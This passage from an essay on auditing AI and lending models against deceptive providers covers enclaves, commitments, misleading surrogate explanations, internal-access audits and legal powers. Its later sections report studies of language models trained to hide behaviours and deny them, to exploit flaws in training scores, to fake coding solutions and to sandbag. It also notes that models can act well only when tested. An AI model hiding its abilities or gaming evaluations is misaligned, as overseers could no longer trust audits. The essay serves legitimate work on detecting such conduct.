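| Same number of processor cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| Graphics processor, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave reduced the speed by only about 10%, although it required a more expensive machine. Most of the extra cost came from giving up the graphics processor. In total, the cost was about 48 times that of a graphics processor. The paper's introduction gives a factor of 21.7, which is the figure without the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect the factor to fall to about five on some newer graphics processors that support enclaves, but they did not measure it. A lender's classifier is small enough to run on an ordinary processor anyway.

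An audit result for a compressed model may not hold for the full model. An enclave can certify that the compressed model was made from the full one, and Schnabl and colleagues would then let the provider serve the full model based on the compressed model's result. But in their tests, the compressed model answered 51.4% of general knowledge questions correctly, while the full model answered 58.9% correctly.

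The guarantee depends on the manufacturer. If the manufacturer leaks its signing key or signs a false statement, the attestation is worthless, and the auditor cannot detect this by any calculation. In the prototype, Amazon supplied both the secure hardware and the cloud service. Researchers have also found flaws in several enclave designs that could let an attacker read protected data or interfere with the program. An attestation identifies the software version, so an auditor can reject versions with known flaws, but not those with unreported ones.

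Running the same audit on hardware from several manufacturers reduces the risk of a false result, since an attacker would have to break every manufacturer's hardware. However, it increases the risk of a leak, because breaking any one manufacturer's hardware would expose the model and the test data. A regulator with public test data may accept this, but a provider with a valuable model has good reason to object.

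### What a valid proof leaves open

A commitment does not force the lender to use the committed model. After a successful audit, the lender could use that model for half its customers and another one for the rest. To prevent this, somebody has to check all customers' decisions, or a random sample of them, against the commitment. The lender also has to publish the commitment in one place. Otherwise, it could show one commitment to the regulator and another to its customers.

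Franzese and colleagues' sampling works only if customers send in their hashes. Borrowers are unlikely to do this by hand, so an application form or phone app would have to do it for them. A lender that writes this software could leave out the customers it treats differently, so an independent app would be safer. Franzese and colleagues also assume that the lender cannot invent customers, which the regulator could enforce by checking identities.

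The test data may not resemble the lender's customers. Drawing fresh data after the commitment stops the lender from preparing for particular applications, but the data could still come from the wrong region or year. *AudiFair* uses generated applications, so it needs no real customers, but its result depends on how realistic those applications are. Auditing actual decisions solves this problem for people who have already applied, and repeating the audit would keep it up to date.

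Even with real customers, the proof doesn't check the numbers that the lender enters. If a clerk records a lower income than the applicant stated, the proof will still be valid as long as the model processes that number correctly. The applicant's signature on the data she submitted would expose the change. For a credit score, the signature should come from the credit bureau, since an applicant may not know her own score.

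Rules outside the model can also change the outcome. Suppose the committed model approves 55% of each group, so the lender can prove a gap of zero. A separate program then rejects one in ten of the approved applicants in group B. The real approval rates are now 55% and 49.5%, and the gap of 0.055 is above the limit. To cover such rules, the lender should commit to the whole decision program, including filters and cut-offs, and the auditor should compare its output with the letter the customer received. Decisions by staff can't be part of such a proof, but the lender can be required to log every case where staff overrule the program. Neither measure covers people whom the lender discouraged from applying.

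Finally, a proof can be correct even if the measure it verifies misses the harm. A lender could approve both groups equally often but charge group B higher interest. It could also refuse everyone in one small postcode, which would barely affect the parity gap. The regulator still has to choose the measure, but Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' design makes a poor choice easier to correct. If customers complain about interest rates, the auditor can request a new calculation on the model that the lender has already committed to. Each result reveals a little more about the model, so the lender may want to limit the number of requests.

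A language model that recognises tests can also pass an audit by behaving well only when tested, even if the proof is valid. Auditing a sample of customers' conversations would avoid this problem if the auditor can judge whether each answer was harmful without seeing more private information than the customer agreed to share.

### Cost, cooperation and legal footing

The objection that proofs take too much time and money is weak for a lender with a simple model. If the time grows in proportion to the number of cases, *AudiFair* could prove the result for 40,000 applications in about three minutes. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare the $8,456 cost of their most expensive audit with the $13 million average for a financial audit of a large listed US company. This makes their audit look somewhat cheaper than it would be, since the figure leaves out the experts who would have to convert the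 model and check the proof system. The objection is much stronger for large language models. Sampling makes an occasional audit possible, but proving every answer is still far too slow, and leading commercial models are probably much larger than 13 billion parameters.

Godinot and colleagues also object that these protocols need the provider's active cooperation, but so does their own oblivious audit. Needing cooperation is a smaller problem than deception in one respect, because a regulator can tell when a provider refuses but often can't tell when it lies. Proofs also remove a common reason for refusing, because they let the provider keep its model and its customers' data private.

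The legal position is less clear, because a duty to let an outsider assess a model does not automatically require the provider to publish a commitment, run a proving program or buy particular hardware. Courts would also have to decide what a failed proof means, since a software error can cause one as easily as fraud can. Signed records help with that decision. In Franzese and colleagues' protocol, the lender and the customer each hold the other's signature, so either can show an investigator what the other sent.

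A regulator with the necessary authority could accept only models that have a current proof. A lender that retrains its model monthly would then need a new commitment and audit each time. The computation would take minutes, but the regulator would need 40,000 fresh applications for each version, or 480,000 a year. For a small lender, finding that many realistic applications could be harder than producing the proofs.

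## Explanations, internal access and the power to demand them

A regulator that can require proofs from a lender could also require other information, such as the reasons for the lender's decisions, a copy of its model, its training data or interviews with its staff. But a lender willing to falsify its answers to test applications may falsify this information too, so the information's usefulness depends on whether the regulator can check it.

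### Reasons for a single decision

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, studied whether a user can catch an online service that gives false reasons for its decisions. They divide the features of a loan application into legitimate ones, such as income, and discriminatory ones, such as age. An applicant who receives a decision and a reason can check that the reason is true of her and fits the decision, but not whether the lender applies the same rule to other people.

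Suppose the lender approves applicants under 60 if they earn at least $30,000, but requires $50,000 from older applicants. When a 62-year-old who earns $40,000 applies, the lender can hide the role of her age as follows:

1. It makes its real decision, using her age, and refuses her.
2. It builds a second model that ignores age and also refuses her. The easiest way is to delete the question about age from the real rule and keep the part that applied to her, which leaves "approve anyone who earns at least $50,000".
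3. It sends her the refusal with a reason from the second model, namely that her income is below $50,000.

Everything she can check is correct. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that no applicant can expose the lie from a single explanation, because a suitable second model always exists. It is also easy to find, since exactly half of all possible models that ignore age would refuse her. (Reversing all of a model's decisions turns one that refuses her into one that approves her, so there are equally many of each.)

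Two decisions can be enough to expose the lie. If a 49-year-old with an otherwise identical application gets the loan, the lender must have used age, unless its decisions vary at random or its rule changed between the two. Le Merrer and Trédan call two such decisions an incoherent pair. A model can produce an incoherent pair if and only if it uses the discriminatory features.

An auditor can find such a pair from the decisions alone. An explanation adds a general claim that is easier to refute. If the lender states that it refuses everyone who earns less than $50,000, any approved customer who earns less is a counterexample, even if she differs from the refused applicant in many other ways. A vague reason, such as "income was an important factor", is consistent with any decision. A regulator that demands explanations should therefore demand complete rules.

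To see how rare incoherent pairs are, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on a German dataset of 1,000 bank customers. They took 50 customers and gave each one the employment, sex and status, age or foreigner status of another. Swapping all four features changed the decision 4.25% of the time, while swapping only sex and status changed it 0.27% of the time. They calculate that a user would have to test between 160 and 2,555 pairs to be 99% confident of finding an incoherent one.

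Those figures are in fact for 99.9% confidence. For 99%, about 106 pairs are enough when all four features change, and about 1,700 when only sex and status change. One borrower can hardly submit hundreds of applications with invented ages. A regulator could, but it would have to send them through the customer website at different times, since a lender that recognises a pair can give both applications the same decision. The test also misses discrimination through a legitimate feature, such as postcode, when most residents of an area belong to one group.

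### A simple model as the explanation

A company can also explain all its decisions at once by supplying a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the real one. In *Washing The Unwashable*, Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022) consider a company whose customers suspect discrimination. The customers send an auditor their data and the decisions they received, and the auditor demands a surrogate that explains these decisions. A dishonest company can look for a surrogate that agrees with most of the decisions but has a smaller parity gap than the real model.

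Suppose 200 customers from each group send in their letters. The lender approved 120 from group A and 100 from group B, a gap of 0.10 in approval rates. The table shows an honest surrogate and a dishonest one. Both agree with 90% of the real decisions.

| | Group A: approved customers it approves | Group A: refused customers it approves | Group B: approved customers it approves | Group B: refused customers it approves | Parity gap |
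|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest surrogate | 108 of 120 | 8 of 80 | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.08 |
| Dishonest surrogate | 105 of 120 | 5 of 80 | 95 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 0 |

Even the honest surrogate understates the gap between the groups because it makes mistakes. With the same error rates in both groups, its gap is the real gap multiplied by the difference between its approval rates for customers the real model approved and those it refused, here 0.10 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.08. The auditor therefore can't assume the provider lied whenever a surrogate shows a smaller gap.

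The dishonest surrogate gives itself away by making different mistakes in the two groups. It turns more approvals into refusals in group A, and more refusals into approvals in group B. Shamsabadi and colleagues measure this with:

divergence = Σ (rate in group A) × ln(rate in group A / rate in group B)

The sum covers four rates: the shares of approved customers whom the surrogate approves and whom it refuses, and the same two shares for refused customers. The honest surrogate has a divergence of zero and the dishonest one about 0.08. The auditor raises an alarm if the divergence exceeds a threshold. With only 400 customers, sampling error alone gives an honest surrogate an average divergence of about 0.02, so the threshold must be well above that. The auditor would catch the dishonest surrogate with a threshold of 0.07 but miss it with one of 0.10.

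The choice of threshold mattered in the experiments too. One model trained on the COMPAS data had a gap of 0.214. With a threshold of 0.2, a company that knew about the test could find a surrogate that imitated the model well, had no gap and still passed. With a stricter threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap the company could show was 0.107, so it could still hide half of the model's gap.

More basically, the test requires the real decisions, and an auditor who has them can calculate the parity gap directly. The test can therefore help show that the company's explanation is misleading, but the auditor doesn't need it to find the discrimination. If the decisions come from the company instead of its customers, the company can falsify them along with the surrogate. The method also covers only yes-or-no decisions and the parity gap.

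Auditors can use software to generate explanations themselves, but a provider can exploit these tools to produce misleading explanations, as Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

### The case for looking inside

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors who can only send queries will struggle to find serious problems. Queries can reveal failures but can't rule them out, because a model has far too many possible inputs to test. The results also depend on which inputs the auditor thinks of. And a company that knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

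"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" recommends two further kinds of access. With white-box access, the auditor can see and use everything inside the model, including its weights. The auditor can then calculate which change to an input would affect the answer most, instead of searching by trial and error. The auditor can also inspect the model's internal state, or train the model further to see whether abilities that the developer tried to remove come back. "Outside-the-box" access covers the training data, code, documentation, deployment details and results of the developer's own tests.

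How much internal access helps an auditor depends on the type of model. A decision tree that rejects everyone from one small postcode could pass an audit of thousands of random queries, but anyone who reads the tree will find the postcode. Nobody can read the billions of weights in a large language model this way.

There are partial substitutes. Suppose an auditor worries that a language model flatters conservative and liberal users by agreeing with them. With queries alone, the auditor can only collect examples in which the model didn't flatter them. With white-box access, the auditor can train a small program to guess a user's politics from the model's internal state. If the program can't, Casper and colleagues consider this stronger evidence that the model treats both groups alike. The program may also fail because it is too weak, and they acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

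*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query access should be the minimum for any audit, because it works for every type of model, carries less risk than deeper access and gives concrete evidence about the system itself. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view that more access is better. But the paper describes the results as "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice, which is true only if the provider gives the auditor the same answers it gives its users.

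### Checking what the provider hands over

If the auditor has a copy of the model, it can run tests in private, so a deceptive provider never sees the queries and cannot change the answers. But the provider can hand over a different model from the one it uses. If the provider is a lender, for example, a regulator can check for this by running customers' applications through the copy and comparing the results with the decision letters they received. If 300 randomly chosen letters all match, the regulator can be 95% confident that the copy disagrees with no more than about 1% of the lender's decisions.

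The copy also lets the regulator check the declared model class, because anyone who reads the program can see whether the lender has added a list of stored answers. The regulator would have to repeat the check after each update.

Training data are harder to check because the lender can delete awkward records before handing the data over. If the model is small and its training is repeatable, the regulator can retrain it on the data supplied and check whether the result matches. Retraining a large language model would be far too expensive, and cryptographic proofs of training are still practical only for much smaller models. Incomplete data can still reveal problems, however. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who examined widely used training datasets and found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

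Documents can be false or incomplete, and employees may repeat the company's version of events. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends several cross-checks:

- The auditor examines a random sample of logs instead of those the company selects.
- It compares the company's public documents with its internal ones.
- It tracks how the company used its computing power, since a large undisclosed training run would leave a gap in the accounts.
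- Employees get protected channels for reporting problems, and possibly rewards for doing so.

If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do. Otherwise, a company with something to hide would do better to refuse than to lie.

### Leaks and trade secrets

Companies object that deeper access could expose their models. A leaked model could help competitors and, if it is powerful, criminals. While lobbying on the draft AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways than access to source code to verify a system's performance, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated and propose three kinds of protection against leaks.

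The technical option is an interface that lets the auditor run any analysis on the model but not copy its weights. The auditor could also develop its tests on a mock model and submit them to be run on the real one. Such an interface is hard to design because the auditor can reconstruct the weights from some combinations of harmless-looking results.

The physical protection is a secure room at the company where auditors work with the model. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly inspects nuclear facilities in person, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. The legal protections are confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules, which financial auditors already follow. Casper and colleagues add that a company's own employees may be a greater risk than its auditors, because competitors regularly try to hire them.

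These measures address the fear of leaks well, but they can make deception easier. If the model stays on the company's servers and the auditor requests its internal values through an interface, the company can compute those values from a different model. The auditor then still has only query access, though with more kinds of queries. An auditor who works on site can inspect the machine, and secure hardware can attest which model produced the values.

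*Frontier AI Auditing* adds that the company should not be able to watch the tests, because it could then prepare for the next audit. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that uses secure Nvidia processors to protect both sides, but so far only on small systems not in commercial use.

### Experiments with hidden behaviour

Researchers can measure the value of internal access by training a model to behave badly in secret and then asking auditors to find out how. Marks and colleagues ran such an exercise in 2025, and three of four teams discovered the model's hidden aim, which was to exploit flaws in how its training scored answers.

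Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made a much larger comparison. They gave each of 56 versions of a Llama model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or praising only researchers from Anthropic, and then trained the models not to admit it. The auditor, an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one additional tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any was right.

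| Tool in addition to ordinary chat | Uses the model's internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Model continues raw text, with many prompts written automatically | No | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's next message, with automatic prompts | No | 53.2% |
| Auditor writes the start of the model's answer, with automatic prompts | No | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without automatic prompts | No | 34.5% to 35.0% |
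| Adjusting the model's internal state towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The best tools did not use the model's internals. The five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models to audit, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models trained more strongly not to confess.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often had useful evidence but failed to use it. For example, a tool showed that one model's internal state was related to programming competitions, a strong clue that the model faked solutions to coding problems. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed it. Tools also distracted the agent. Models adjusted towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

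The results are therefore only weak evidence that internal access is useless, since a more capable investigator might use it better. In one case, the agent identified a model's hidden opposition to AI regulation in one of 16 attempts with chat alone, and in 14 of 16 with a tool that describes the model's internal state in words. But automatic prompts did slightly better, succeeding in 15.

The experiment is also weak evidence about deceptive providers. The models concealed their behaviour, but the auditor always knew that it was querying the right model. A company that controls the chat could have answered with a harmless model instead, and none of the query tools would have helped. An auditor also couldn't use the best of these tools through an ordinary chat window, because they require control over the format of the prompt. Every model had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't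 show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none.

False accusations were a serious problem in a game run by the UK AI Security Institute. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked a team of auditors which of five models were hiding their abilities. The models' makers tried to fool the auditors, as a malicious developer would. The auditors could read transcripts, try different prompts and inspect the models' internal state, but they classified only one of the five correctly and accused all three that were hiding nothing.

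When the auditors could also train the models, they classified two correctly. Training on a single correct answer made the models that were hiding their abilities perform fully, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so the auditors could not always tell them apart. A company could still use such training to find out what its model can do, even if an auditor can't use it to prove that the model was hiding anything. Five models and one team are too few to estimate how often auditors would succeed, but the result suggests that access to the weights doesn't guarantee that auditors can tell whether a model is hiding its abilities.

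### What it would take to rule out deception

The four assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* differ in what the auditor has to assume, as the table shows. The paper calls its cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | What the auditor assumes about the company | Estimated cost | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its statements are mostly true | $300,000 to $600,000 | Best current practice |
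| 2 | It is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more | Near-term goal for leading companies |
| 3 | It has not tampered with the monitoring or the hardware | Several million dollars a year | Very difficult |
| 4 | It has no method of evasion unknown to the experts who designed the checks | Several million dollars a year | Not feasible |

At level 2, auditors spend months collecting their own evidence and check that the model they test is the one in use. They can discover carelessness and cherry-picked test results, but not a long-running effort to conceal something. At level 3, several auditors have access to the whole company for years, and they can detect most concealment. Even so, *Frontier AI Auditing* concludes that someone who expected the company to cheat whenever it could would not rely on level 3 when the stakes are very high.

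Level 4 is for that person. It borrows from the verification of arms control treaties and treats the company as a well-funded opponent. The main requirements are:

- The hardware attests which programs it runs, and auditors take samples of it apart to look for tampering.
- The company keeps logs across all its computers that it cannot alter unnoticed.
- Several audit teams, chosen independently and with nothing in common that the company could compromise, check the same claims.
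- Inspectors visit without warning and can interview any employee.
- Other experts attack the checks themselves to find out whether a company could evade them.

Such an audit should detect even fairly small secret training runs and copies of a model with the safeguards removed. No company meets this standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated that the methods could be ready by late 2027 if large investments began soon.

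The requirements are demanding partly because the leading AI companies train many models in huge data centres. A regulator checking one lender's decision tree has a much easier task. It can read the whole program, test it in private and compare its results with customers' letters. It wouldn't need to take processors apart, though it would still have to watch for decisions made outside the program.

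### Who can compel access

All of these methods require a company to give the auditor access. Casper and colleagues point out that many laws and proposals that call for audits don't specify how much access the auditor gets. By early 2024, all known outside audits of the most advanced models had relied on queries, which suggests that companies rarely offer more access voluntarily.

The European Commission has some of the strongest powers to demand access. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose AI model to investigate systemic risks, or when the information it has requested from the company is insufficient. It can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts. A company that refuses access, or gives misleading information in response to a request, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide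 annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 92 doesn't apply to a lender's loan classifier, which is not a general-purpose model.

Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission can order the largest online platforms and search engines to give it access to their databases and algorithms and to explain how these work. The companies must also pay for an independent audit at least once a year and give the auditors the data and access to premises they need.

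Journalists and groups of customers cannot use these powers to obtain a copy of a model. The Commission can, but it would still have to check that the code it received is the code the company runs. A fine for misleading information helps with this only if there is a real chance of discovering the lie.

California has so far concentrated on the auditors. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws in September 2026, one setting standards for organisations that verify AI systems and the other creating a register of evaluators. A group of experts is due to recommend in November whether developers of the most powerful systems must embed evaluators in their companies, and whether the state should define an adequate audit. A bill in Congress, the Frontier Act, would make testing a federal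 requirement.

The heads of leading AI companies have also committed to independent evaluations, after AI agents attacked business and government websites during tests of the agents' hacking abilities. A company that keeps such a promise could give auditors more access than any law requires. But a company has the most reason to withdraw a voluntary promise when it has something to hide, so auditors can't rely on the promise in that case.

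### Who pays the auditor

A right of access is of little use if the auditor doesn't want to find problems. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl objects to a proposal by Fathom, a non-profit, under which the government would set safety standards and license private organisations to check compliance. AI developers could choose which organisation audited them and would get some protection from liability if it certified them. An organisation that failed to uphold the standards could lose its licence.

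Scholl expects developers to choose whoever is quickest and cheapest. He compares the proposal to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate packages of loans. If one agency refused to give the top rating, the bank could go to another. The government licensed these agencies too, but a strict agency lost business immediately, while the penalties for lax ratings came years later and never threatened an agency's survival.

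Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that independent verifiers would keep technical facts separate from political decisions. Supporters also expect competition to produce better tests. Assigning auditors at random would stop developers from shopping around, but Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition. A regulator could preserve competition under random assignment by secretly giving auditors models with known faults, like those Sheshadri and colleagues built, and assigning more work to the auditors who find the most.

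Another option is to change how auditors are funded. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to pay into a common fund for evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. From level 3 upwards, *Frontier AI Auditing* requires payment to come from a source other than the audited company. At lower levels, it accepts disclosure of financial ties, along with waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies.

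In a joint letter, more than 200 researchers and evaluators ask for full editorial control over audit reports. They also want companies to give several groups of evaluators the same access as the companies' own safety staff. Having several groups would make it harder for a company to rely on one friendly auditor.

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only because the law requires it. Assessors may then find it harder to persuade them to make deeper changes. This is a good reason not to reduce audits to a checklist, but a weaker argument against compulsory access, because a company that intends to deceive its auditor would not cooperate voluntarily anyway.

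Changing who pays would also leave part of the problem unsolved. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind both laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators feel they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in. An evaluator paid from a common fund would have the same worry as long as the company decides who gets access. To remove that worry, the law would have to let evaluators return after an unfavourable report even if the company objects.
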